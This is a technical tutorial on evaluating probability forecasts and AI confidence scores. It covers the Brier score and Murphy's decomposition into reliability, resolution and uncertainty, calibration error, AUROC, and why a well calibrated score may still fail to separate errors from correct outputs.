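# Calibration and discrimination in probability forecasts: what the Brier score decomposition shows and what a safety argument needs

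## Confidence scores, calibration and discrimination

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. Weather services give such forecasts for rain, doctors give them for the return of a tumour, and many AI systems now give them about their own outputs. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the event then occurs. If rain forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases in which the event occurs than to cases in which it does not. Researchers disagree over which property matters more.

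For an AI system, the event of interest is usually an error. A classifier that reads chest X-rays or a language model that answers questions, for example, might attach an error probability to each output, the chance that the output is wrong. Confidence is one minus that probability. A safety function uses the error probability to accept or reject the output, and a rejected output might go to a person or trigger a fallback. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic network that passes control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

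A classifier's confidence is usually the probability that its last layer assigns to the class it chooses. Language models provide several signals of confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly on another, so a claim about "the model's confidence" is incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

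Now suppose that a developer checks 10,000 outputs of such a system and finds that 1,000 are wrong. The base rate of errors is 0.1. The safety function should reject as many of the 1,000 errors as it can without throwing away too many of the 9,000 correct outputs. To keep the arithmetic small, let the system state only two different error probabilities, with these invented results:

| Stated error probability | Outputs | Wrong | Correct | Observed error rate |
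|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 400 | 7,600 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 0.30 |

### The Brier score

The best-known single mark for probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to fix a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could hedge, and forecast something other than what they expected to happen, because that earned a better grade. He wanted a grade that gave them no reason to. For a yes-or-no event, the modern form of his score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

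$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated error probability of output $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

In the example, a wrong output with a stated probability of 0.05 has a squared error of $0.95^2=0.9025$, and a correct one has a squared error of $0.05^2=0.0025$. The squared errors in the first row of the table therefore add up to $400\times0.9025+7{,}600\times0.0025=380$. In the second row, every output has a squared error of 0.25, right or wrong, for a total of 500. The Brier score is the mean squared error, which is 880 divided by 10,000, or 0.088.

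Whether 0.088 is a good score depends on the base rate, because even an uninformative forecast gets a low Brier score when the event is rare. At a base rate of 10%, a system that stated 0.1 for every output would score 0.090. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) gives the same figure for an uninformative medical model when 10% of patients have the outcome. The invented system improves on 0.090 by 0.002.

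Older papers may report Brier scores on a different scale. Brier added up the squared differences for both rain and no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2, while the modern one runs from 0 to 1. His worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time. On the modern scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

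The property Brier was after now has a name. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy, in 1956, with the first clear statement of the idea. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the forecaster believes that the chance of an error is $q$ and states $p$, the expected cost is

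$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero exactly when $p=q$. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3, the average Brier score they should expect is 0.21 for stating 0.3, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 0.

Other plausible-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly stating 0.3 and only 0.30 for stating 0. A system trained on that rule would learn to report 0 whenever the probability was below one half.

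### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, for every error probability $p$ it assigns, a share $p$ of the outputs given that probability are wrong. Guo and colleagues use confidence instead of error probability, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong, and neither result can confirm or refute a stated error probability of 0.2.

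Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts the outputs into bins of similar stated probability, computes the observed error rate in each bin, and plots it against the average stated probability. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the point for 0.05 lies on the diagonal, but the point for 0.50 is well below it, at 0.30, because the system overstates the risk in that group. The plot doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, so many analysts add a histogram. Brier had already asked for those counts next to the observed frequencies.

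Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between stated and observed rates, ignoring sign and weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b\bigr|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ outputs, with observed error rate $\bar{y}_b$ and mean stated error probability $\bar{p}_b$. The first group in the example contributes nothing. The second holds a fifth of the outputs and is off by 0.20, so the ECE is 0.04.

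ECE is popular because it is easy to compute and explain, but it has several weaknesses. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 calibration metrics, many of them attempts to fix ECE. Most systems state thousands of distinct probabilities, so the evaluator has to group them into bins (usually 10, 15 or 20), and the result can change with the choice of bins. Measured ECE also tends to shrink as the test set grows, even if the system's calibration stays the same, so figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Another of Lane's objections seems more serious for safety work. ECE measures absolute gaps, so a system that states an error probability of 0.001 when the true rate is 0.01 has a gap of only 0.009, even though it understates the risk by a factor of ten. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that ECE is also not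 a proper scoring rule.

Miscalibration is often easy to correct by recalibration, which means changing the stated probabilities after training so that they match observed rates. Brier recommended something similar after tabulating 85 rain forecasts. It rained on only half of the occasions when the stated chance was 0.80 or more, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

Guo and colleagues describe the standard methods for neural networks, all of which learn the adjustment from held-out data. Histogram binning replaces each stated value with the observed rate in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters, and temperature scaling is a variant with one. They all assume that later data will resemble the held-out data. In the example, recalibration would turn every 0.50 into 0.30,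 which takes the ECE from 0.04 to zero and the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.080. (A developer would have to confirm those gains on fresh outputs.)

### Discrimination

To assess calibration, we take the outputs given a particular confidence score and measure how often they were wrong. For discrimination, we separate the errors from the correct outputs and compare their scores. Steyerberg and colleagues describe discrimination in patients as whether those who have the outcome get higher risk predictions than those who do not.

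A safety function that must accept or reject outputs needs a threshold, and any threshold produces two rates. The hit rate is the share of errors that the function rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The verification guide published by CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, illustrates both with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters predicted rain on 82 of the 105 days when it fell, a hit rate of 0.78, and on 38 of the 260 dry days, a false alarm rate of 0.15.

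The guide distinguishes the false alarm rate from the false alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are false (38 of 120, or 0.32). The names are easy to confuse, and the two quantities can differ widely when errors are rare. In the running example, suppose the safety function rejects every output with a stated error probability of 0.50. It catches 600 of the 1,000 errors, a hit rate of 0.60, and rejects 1,400 of the 9,000 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of about 0.16. But 1,400 of its 2,000 rejections are correct outputs, so the false alarm ratio is 0.70.

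Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. The ROC (relative, or receiver, operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the safety function rejects nothing to the corner where it rejects everything. If the score carries no information about errors, the curve is the diagonal between those corners. If the score is perfect, the curve rises vertically to a hit rate of 1 before there are any false alarms.

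AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn error has a higher score than a randomly drawn correct output, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. In the example, there are 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million pairs of one error and one correct output. The error has the higher score in 4.56 million pairs, and the scores tie in 3.88 million. Counting half of the ties gives 6.5 million out of 9 million, an AUROC of 0.72. Medical papers often call AUROC the c statistic.

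AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, not their sizes, so an analyst can also compute it for scores that are not probabilities. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does this for several candidate signals, including the classifier's decision margin and the disagreement between its answers on altered copies of an image.

### Errors or correct outputs as the event

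In all the definitions above, the forecast event is an error. In much of the machine-learning literature, it is instead a correct output. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, the model writes its reasoning, its answer, and then a numerical probability that the answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) uses the same convention.

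Converting between confidence and error probability is mostly harmless. The Brier score stays the same because replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $y$ with $1-y$ only changes the sign inside the square. ECE stays the same if the bins are mirrored. AUROC also stays the same, because an error with a higher error probability than a correct output has a lower confidence than that output. But reversing only $p$ or only $y$ can give wrong results. For example, using confidence in a calculation that expects error probability turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28.

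Some results do depend on whether correct outputs or errors count as positives. Overconfidence puts points below the diagonal on a reliability diagram for correctness and above it on one for errors. The area under the precision–recall curve, also a common summary of error detection, depends heavily on the choice of positive class, so *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) insists that researchers specify it. The class also needs to be specified for the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists among the common measures. If errors are the positives, this rate is the share of correct outputs that the safety function rejects when it catches 95% of errors. If correct outputs are the positives, it is the share of errors that the safety function accepts when it accepts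 95% of correct outputs.

### What a calibration report would establish

Developers of language models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to OLMo 3. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and mention the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. One reason they give is that when two models are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence tracks its correctness is much more useful, because low confidence flags its errors.

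The running example has the same proportions. Suppose a developer follows the advice and correctly reports that the system's confidence is calibrated on the 10,000 outputs. What does this show about finding the 1,000 errors?

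## How the Brier score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A system can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its wrong outputs from its correct ones. A system that states an error probability of 0.10 for each of the 10,000 outputs is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% are wrong. But all its outputs have the same score, so a safety function has no basis for rejecting one rather than another.

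In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that separates the two properties inside the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\mathrm{REL}-\mathrm{RES}+\mathrm{UNC}$$

REL, the reliability term, measures miscalibration. RES, the resolution term, measures how far the observed error rates at different stated probabilities differ from the base rate. UNC, the uncertainty term, depends only on the base rate. The name "reliability" is unfortunate because zero is the best value and a large value means an unreliable forecast. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest calling the term "miscalibration" instead.

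### Deriving the identity

If a system states only $K$ different error probabilities, we can group its outputs by stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ outputs, a stated probability $P_k$ and an observed error rate $\bar{y}_k$. The base rate over all $N$ outputs is $\bar{y}$.

Within group $k$, a share $\bar{y}_k$ of the outputs is wrong, and each of these has a squared error of $(1-P_k)^2$. The correct outputs each have a squared error of $P_k^2$. The mean squared error of the group is therefore

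$$\bar{y}_k(1-P_k)^2+(1-\bar{y}_k)P_k^2=(P_k-\bar{y}_k)^2+\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k).$$

This is the same line of algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed error rate in place of the forecaster's belief. The Brier score is the average over groups, weighted by size:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

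Refinement is the Brier score that would remain if every stated probability matched the observed rate of its group. It is low when each group consists almost entirely of errors or almost entirely of correct outputs.

The last step is to compare refinement with the base rate. Resolution is the weighted average of $(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2$. Because the weighted average of the group rates is the base rate itself, expanding the square gives

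$$\mathrm{RES}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\bar{y}_k^2-\bar{y}^2.$$

Refinement is $\bar{y}-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\bar{y}_k^2$. Adding resolution to it gives $\bar{y}-\bar{y}^2=\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which is the uncertainty term. Refinement therefore equals uncertainty minus resolution, and substituting that into the Brier score gives Murphy's identity.

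The system in the previous section had observed error rates of 0.05 and 0.30 in its two groups, and it overstated the second by 0.20. Its reliability term is $0.2\times0.20^2=0.008$, its resolution is $0.8\times0.05^2+0.2\times0.20^2=0.010$, and its uncertainty term is $0.1\times0.9=0.090$. The Brier score is therefore $0.008-0.010+0.090=0.088$, which matches the direct calculation. The system improved on an uninformative forecast by only 0.002 because miscalibration cancelled most of its resolution.

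### The terms as differences between three forecasts

Murphy's own proof was long and partly geometrical. A simpler reading of the terms comes from Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, who compares three forecasts of the same outcomes. One is the forecast as issued. The recalibrated forecast replaces each stated probability with the observed rate of its group. The constant forecast states the base rate every time. Then

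$$\mathrm{REL}=\mathrm{BS}_{\text{issued}}-\mathrm{BS}_{\text{recalibrated}},\qquad \mathrm{RES}=\mathrm{BS}_{\text{constant}}-\mathrm{BS}_{\text{recalibrated}},\qquad \mathrm{UNC}=\mathrm{BS}_{\text{constant}}.$$

By the derivation above, recalibration removes the reliability term and leaves the refinement, and a forecaster who always states the base rate scores $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. The reliability term is therefore how much recalibrating with hindsight would improve the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

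The base rate can be too easy to beat as a reference forecast. Siegert shows how much the choice of reference matters, using 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature. He scored them in kelvin, with a relative of the Brier score for forecasts of a quantity. The resolution was 0.079 K compared with a constant forecast based on all the summers, but 0.043 K compared with a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, because the record had a trend that anybody could have used. The reliability term was the same for both. A developer of an AI system might similarly know that some kinds of question have higher error rates than others. If the developer used those rates as the reference forecast, resolution would measure only what the confidence score adds to them.

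### Three scores for the same outputs

Suppose the developer can attach any of three confidence scores to the 10,000 outputs. Score A is the constant forecast. Scores B and C divide the outputs into the same two groups, but B's probabilities for those groups differ from C's.

| Score | Stated error probabilities | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
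| A | 0.10 for all 10,000 outputs (1,000 wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0.02 for 8,000 (160 wrong); 0.42 for 2,000 (840 wrong) | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.001 for B's lower group; 0.04 for B's upper group | 0.0292 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0936 |

A is the calibrated system from the start of this section. All its outputs fall into one group, whose error rate is the base rate, so it has no resolution. Any threshold on A's forecasts rejects either every output or none. To reject 2,000 outputs, the safety function would have to pick them at random, and on average it would catch 200 of the 1,000 errors.

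B is also perfectly calibrated, since 160 is 2% of 8,000 and 840 is 42% of 2,000. Its resolution is $0.8\times0.08^2+0.2\times0.32^2=0.0256$. A safety function that rejects the 2,000 outputs in B's upper group catches 840 errors, or 84% of the total, but also rejects 1,160 correct outputs. A and B both have a reliability term of zero and an ECE of zero, so a calibration report could not distinguish them.

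C badly understates the risk, since its stated probabilities imply about 88 errors in 10,000 outputs and there are actually 1,000. Its reliability term is $0.8\times0.019^2+0.2\times0.38^2=0.0292$, which is larger than its resolution, so C has a worse Brier score than A. But C's upper group contains the same 2,000 outputs as B's, and rejecting that group catches the same 840 errors. The AUROC is 0.50 for A and 0.86 for both B and C. The developer would still need to know where to put the threshold, because a safety function that rejected outputs with stated probabilities above 0.10 would work for B but reject nothing under C.

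A developer who chose between A and C on the Brier score alone would pick A and lose all ability to find errors. That choice looks even worse if the forecasts can be recalibrated, because changing C's 0.001 to 0.02 and its 0.04 to 0.42 turns it into B. Recalibration can't help A find errors, because A gives every case the same value.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives an example with the same structure. An event has a probability of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, each equally often. The forecaster states the true probability except in the 0.55 cases, where he states 1. The reliability term is then 0.0338 and the resolution 0.0292, so the Brier score is 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.21 of a constant forecast of 0.30. Siegert calls the forecast "useless" in that sense. It is useless only to somebody who takes the stated probabilities at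 face value, because replacing 1 with 0.55 would lower the Brier score to 0.181.

The decomposition does not force a forecaster to trade calibration for resolution. A and B, for example, are equally well calibrated but differ greatly in resolution. Merkle and Hartman point out that if two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same questions, one cannot be better than the other on both calibration and resolution. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to be good at both, but the arithmetic holds only when the Brier scores are equal. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, argues that forecasters could often face a trade-off in practice, but that claim needs evidence from forecasters.

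Resolution also differs from discrimination because it squares each group's distance from the base rate, so it doesn't depend on direction. If a system swapped B's labels, stating 0.42 for the group with 2% errors and 0.02 for the group with 42%, its resolution would still be 0.0256, but a safety function that rejected high scores would mostly discard correct outputs. The mistake would appear in the reliability term, which would rise to 0.16.

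Psychologists sometimes use an alternative decomposition that Yates proposed in 1982. As Merkle and Hartman explain, it measures discrimination by the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and it doesn't require grouping equal forecasts. But the covariance depends on the scale of the stated probabilities. It is 0.0256 for B and 0.0025 for C, even though B and C distinguish errors from correct outputs equally well. Murphy's resolution is therefore the better measure for anyone who intends to recalibrate.

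### Other proper scores

Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982, and Bröcker extended it to forecasts with any finite number of outcomes.

His proof uses two quantities that any such score defines. The entropy $e(q)$ is the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probability $q$. The divergence $d(p,q)$ is the extra expected penalty for stating $p$ when the true probability is $q$. For the Brier score, the entropy is $q(1-q)$ and the divergence is $(p-q)^2$. The mean score in group $k$ is then $e(\bar{y}_k)+d(P_k,\bar{y}_k)$. Averaging over groups, and comparing each group's rate with the base rate as before, gives

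$$\bar{S}=e(\bar{y})-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,d(\bar{y},\bar{y}_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,d(P_k,\bar{y}_k).$$

From left to right, these are the uncertainty term, the resolution and the reliability term.

The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On this score A gets 0.325, B gets 0.214 and C gets 0.386. The order is the same as on the Brier score, but C is 19% worse than A instead of 4%. The logarithmic score penalises C more heavily for giving small probabilities to errors that happen often.

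Bröcker's work implies that no strictly proper score gives A higher resolution than B. Following DeGroot and Fienberg, he calls one forecast sufficient for another if someone who had only the first could imitate the second by relabelling the first's values or adding randomness. A sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution as the forecast it can imitate, on every strictly proper score. B is sufficient for A, since a user can always ignore B and state 0.10. B and C are sufficient for each other, so they have equal resolution. In many pairs of real forecasts, neither is sufficient for the other, because each contains some information that the other lacks. For those pairs, the choice of score can decide which has more resolution.

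Pohle extends the split further, to forecasts of averages and other single numbers. He interprets resolution as the information content of a forecast and calibration as the absence of systematic mistakes. In one application, he examined the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict inflation and economic growth, and found no sign of miscalibration in their average forecasts. But the forecasts were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. He traced the drop in accuracy to a loss of resolution, which a check of calibration alone would have missed.

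### Estimating the terms from data

The examples so far have a handful of stated probabilities and thousands of outputs for each. Real systems usually state a different probability for almost every output, which makes Murphy's formula uninformative. If every output forms its own group, each observed error rate is either 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecast is then perfect, so the reliability term equals the whole Brier score and the resolution term equals the uncertainty term. Both equalities hold however good or bad the system is.

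The usual remedy is binning, as for ECE, with each bin treated as a group that has its average stated probability. This creates a new problem. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score if the stated probabilities vary within a bin. The exact version has five terms:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\mathrm{REL}-\mathrm{RES}+\mathrm{UNC}+\mathrm{WBV}-\mathrm{WBC}$$

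WBV is the average within-bin variance of the stated probabilities. WBC is twice the average within-bin covariance between the stated probability and the outcome.

In the extreme case, all of score B's outputs go into one bin. The average stated probability and the observed error rate are both 0.10, so the reliability and resolution terms are both zero and B looks identical to A. The three terms add up to 0.0900, but B's Brier score is 0.0644. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.0256 and subtracting the covariance term of 0.0512 accounts for the difference.

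The error shrinks with more bins but can still be large. Stephenson and colleagues analysed 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three traditional terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding the two extra terms to the resolution, because a one-to-one recalibration of the stated probabilities cannot easily remove them. In the one-bin example, this restores B's resolution to 0.0256.

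Siegert puts the extra terms in the reliability term instead, because they fall there when the components are calculated as differences between Brier scores. With a single bin, the recalibrated version of B would be the constant 0.10, which is worse than B itself, so the reliability term would be negative. His rule is to keep the issued forecast when recalibration makes it worse. For B, this gives a reliability term of zero and a resolution of 0.0256, so the two approaches agree here, though they may not on real data.

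The reliability and resolution terms also depend on the method of recalibration. Siegert turned his temperature forecasts into a yes-or-no question, whether each summer would be warmer than the last, and recalibrated the 27 forecasts in two ways. With five bins, the reliability term was 0.022 and the resolution term was 0.125. With logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, they were 0.010 and 0.113. Changing the method thus cut the measured miscalibration of the same forecasts by about half. The sample was very small, with only four to eight forecasts in each bin, so some of the apparent miscalibration was probably due to chance.

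Chance also makes the estimates of reliability and resolution too high on average. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, the observed error rate in a group will differ somewhat from the stated probability, and because the gap is squared, a difference in either direction counts as miscalibration. If an evaluator tested score B on only 100 outputs, 80 from the lower group and 20 from the upper, the reliability term would average about 0.0026, though its true value is zero. Resolution would also be too high, by about 0.002. On 10,000 outputs, both errors would be a hundred times smaller. Lane's observation that measured ECE shrinks as test sets grow has a similar cause.

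Ferro and Fricker proposed a correction in 2012. For the reliability term, it subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance:

$$\mathrm{REL}'=\mathrm{REL}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k:\,n_k>1}\frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)$$

Siegert tested the correction on the invented forecaster who states 1 instead of 0.55, because the true values of that forecaster's terms are known. In 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, the uncorrected estimates of the reliability term and the resolution were both too high by 0.0032 on average, roughly a tenth of their true values. After correction, the average errors were −0.0012 for the reliability term and −0.0003 for the resolution. The corrected estimates can be negative, although the true values cannot be.

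### Letting the data choose the bins

None of these corrections removes the analyst's choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, so an evaluator with an interest in the result could pick the most flattering one.

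Their alternative, CORP, uses isotonic regression instead of chosen bins. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. CORP assumes only that the true error rate never falls as the stated error probability rises.

The algorithm sorts the outputs by stated error probability and gives each an observed rate of 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was correct. Whenever a rate is higher than the next, the algorithm pools the two and gives them the average across their outputs. It repeats this until no rate is higher than the next. For example, if seven outputs have the rates 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 in order, the algorithm first pools the second and third, which gives 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth, so all three go into one pool with a rate of 1/3. The fifth and sixth form a pool with a rate of 1/2. The final sequence is 0, 1/3, 1/3,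 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1, and each run of equal rates is a bin.

The result is a recalibrated forecast. Comparing the scores of the issued, recalibrated and constant forecasts gives the components, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. These combine to give the issued forecast's score exactly, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. If the system states only a few values and the observed rates rise with them, as for A, B and C, the components equal Murphy's. The method works for any proper score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) includes a version of Murphy's identity based on isotonic regression in a general framework for evaluating classifiers.

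CORP and Murphy's formula give different results for the system that mixed up B's labels. Its observed error rate falls as the stated probability rises, so CORP pools all the forecasts into one bin with an error rate of 0.10. This gives a discrimination of zero, whereas Murphy's resolution was 0.0256. The CORP result is more useful for a safety function that rejects high scores.

The method doesn't remove the effects of chance. It fits the recalibration curve to the same outputs that it evaluates, and miscalibration cannot be negative, so a perfectly calibrated system will usually show a little miscalibration in a small sample. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated forecast's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. The band assumes that the cases are independent, which might not hold for outputs such as successive answers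 in one conversation.

### Solar flares and recessions

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, applied the method to forecasts from several space-weather services. Each day, these services state the probability of a solar flare above a given strength on the following day. Over the 577 days compared, in 2016 and 2017, flares in the weaker of two classes occurred on 30.3% of days, which gives an uncertainty term of 0.211.

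| Forecast | Issued by | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| SIDC | Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| ASSA | Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.177 |
| MCSTAT | Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

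The last column is the Brier score minus the miscalibration. NOAA is the best on every measure. ASSA and MCSTAT resemble scores A and C in a milder form. ASSA is almost as well calibrated as NOAA but has less than half NOAA's discrimination. MCSTAT has about five times ASSA's miscalibration and about one and a half times its discrimination. ASSA has the better Brier score as issued, but after recalibration MCSTAT would be ahead of ASSA and nearly level with SIDC.

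Those recalibrated figures are optimistic, because the method fits the curve to the very days on which it computes the score.

The ranking of ASSA and MCSTAT also depends on which proper score is used. On the logarithmic score, MCSTAT gets 0.587, while ASSA gets an infinite penalty because it at least once assigned zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

In a second comparison in the 2023 paper, the less calibrated forecast had the better Brier score. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters state the probability that US output will shrink in a coming quarter. For 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the average forecast of all participants with the forecasts of one frequent participant, forecaster 65. One quarter ahead, the average had more than twice the individual's miscalibration (0.045 against 0.019), but it also had about twice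 the discrimination (0.104 against 0.053), so its Brier score was better (0.118 against 0.143). Two quarters ahead, both had a miscalibration of 0.043. The individual's discrimination had fallen to 0.013, and the resulting Brier score of 0.207 was worse than the 0.177 that a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored.

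## How AUROC relates to calibration error

Evaluators often measure discrimination with AUROC and miscalibration with ECE, instead of Murphy's resolution and reliability terms. Neither number determines the other. But if a score is perfectly calibrated, an evaluator can calculate its AUROC from the stated probabilities without knowing which outputs were wrong.

### One AUROC, many calibration errors

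AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation, such as dividing every stated probability by ten, can change ECE but not AUROC. The transformation keeps the outputs in the same order and creates no ties. Thresholds can therefore still split the outputs in the same ways, with the same hit rates and false alarm rates, so the ROC curve does not change. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, suggest that this invariance is one reason for the curve's popularity.

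The table shows both measures for scores A, B and C from the previous section. The last row uses B's two groups with error probabilities that are far too high.

| Score | Stated error probabilities | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 for every output | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 and 0.42 | 0.856 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 and 0.04 | 0.856 | 0.091 |
| B's groups, relabelled | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.882 |

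A and B have the same ECE but different AUROCs. The last three rows have the same AUROC, but their ECE ranges from zero to 0.882. *Doubly Optimized Calibrated Support Vector Machine (DOC-SVM)* (Jiang, Menon and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example with 20 simulated subjects and two models. The second model's probabilities are one tenth of the first's, but the ROC curves are identical.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call calibration and discrimination "fully orthogonal". One of their examples is a model that assigns a probability slightly below 0.5 to every negative case and slightly above 0.5 to every positive one. They describe this model as discriminating perfectly but maximally miscalibrated, which is an exaggeration because its ECE is just under 0.5. If 10% of outputs were errors, a model that assigned a 0.98 probability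 of error to every correct output and 0.99 to every error would also discriminate perfectly, and its ECE would be 0.883.

The invariance requires a *strictly* increasing transformation. If a developer rounded C's probabilities to the nearest 10%, both groups would get an error probability of zero and the AUROC would fall from 0.856 to 0.5. Rounding B's probabilities would not change its AUROC, because 0.02 and 0.42 would become 0 and 0.4.

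### The AUROC of a calibrated score

"Orthogonal" is also too strong because calibration determines how AUROC depends on the stated probabilities, though it does not by itself determine AUROC's value.

Draw two outputs independently at random, with stated error probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the score is calibrated, the chance that the first output is wrong and the second is correct is $p_1(1-p_2)$. The average of this chance over all possible draws is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the base rate. AUROC is the share of these cases in which the wrong output has the higher score, plus half the share in which the scores tie:

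$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{E\bigl[p_1(1-p_2)\,\mathbf{1}(p_1>p_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12E\bigl[p_1(1-p_2)\,\mathbf{1}(p_1=p_2)\bigr]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side contains no outcomes. Even the base rate equals the average stated probability if the score is calibrated.

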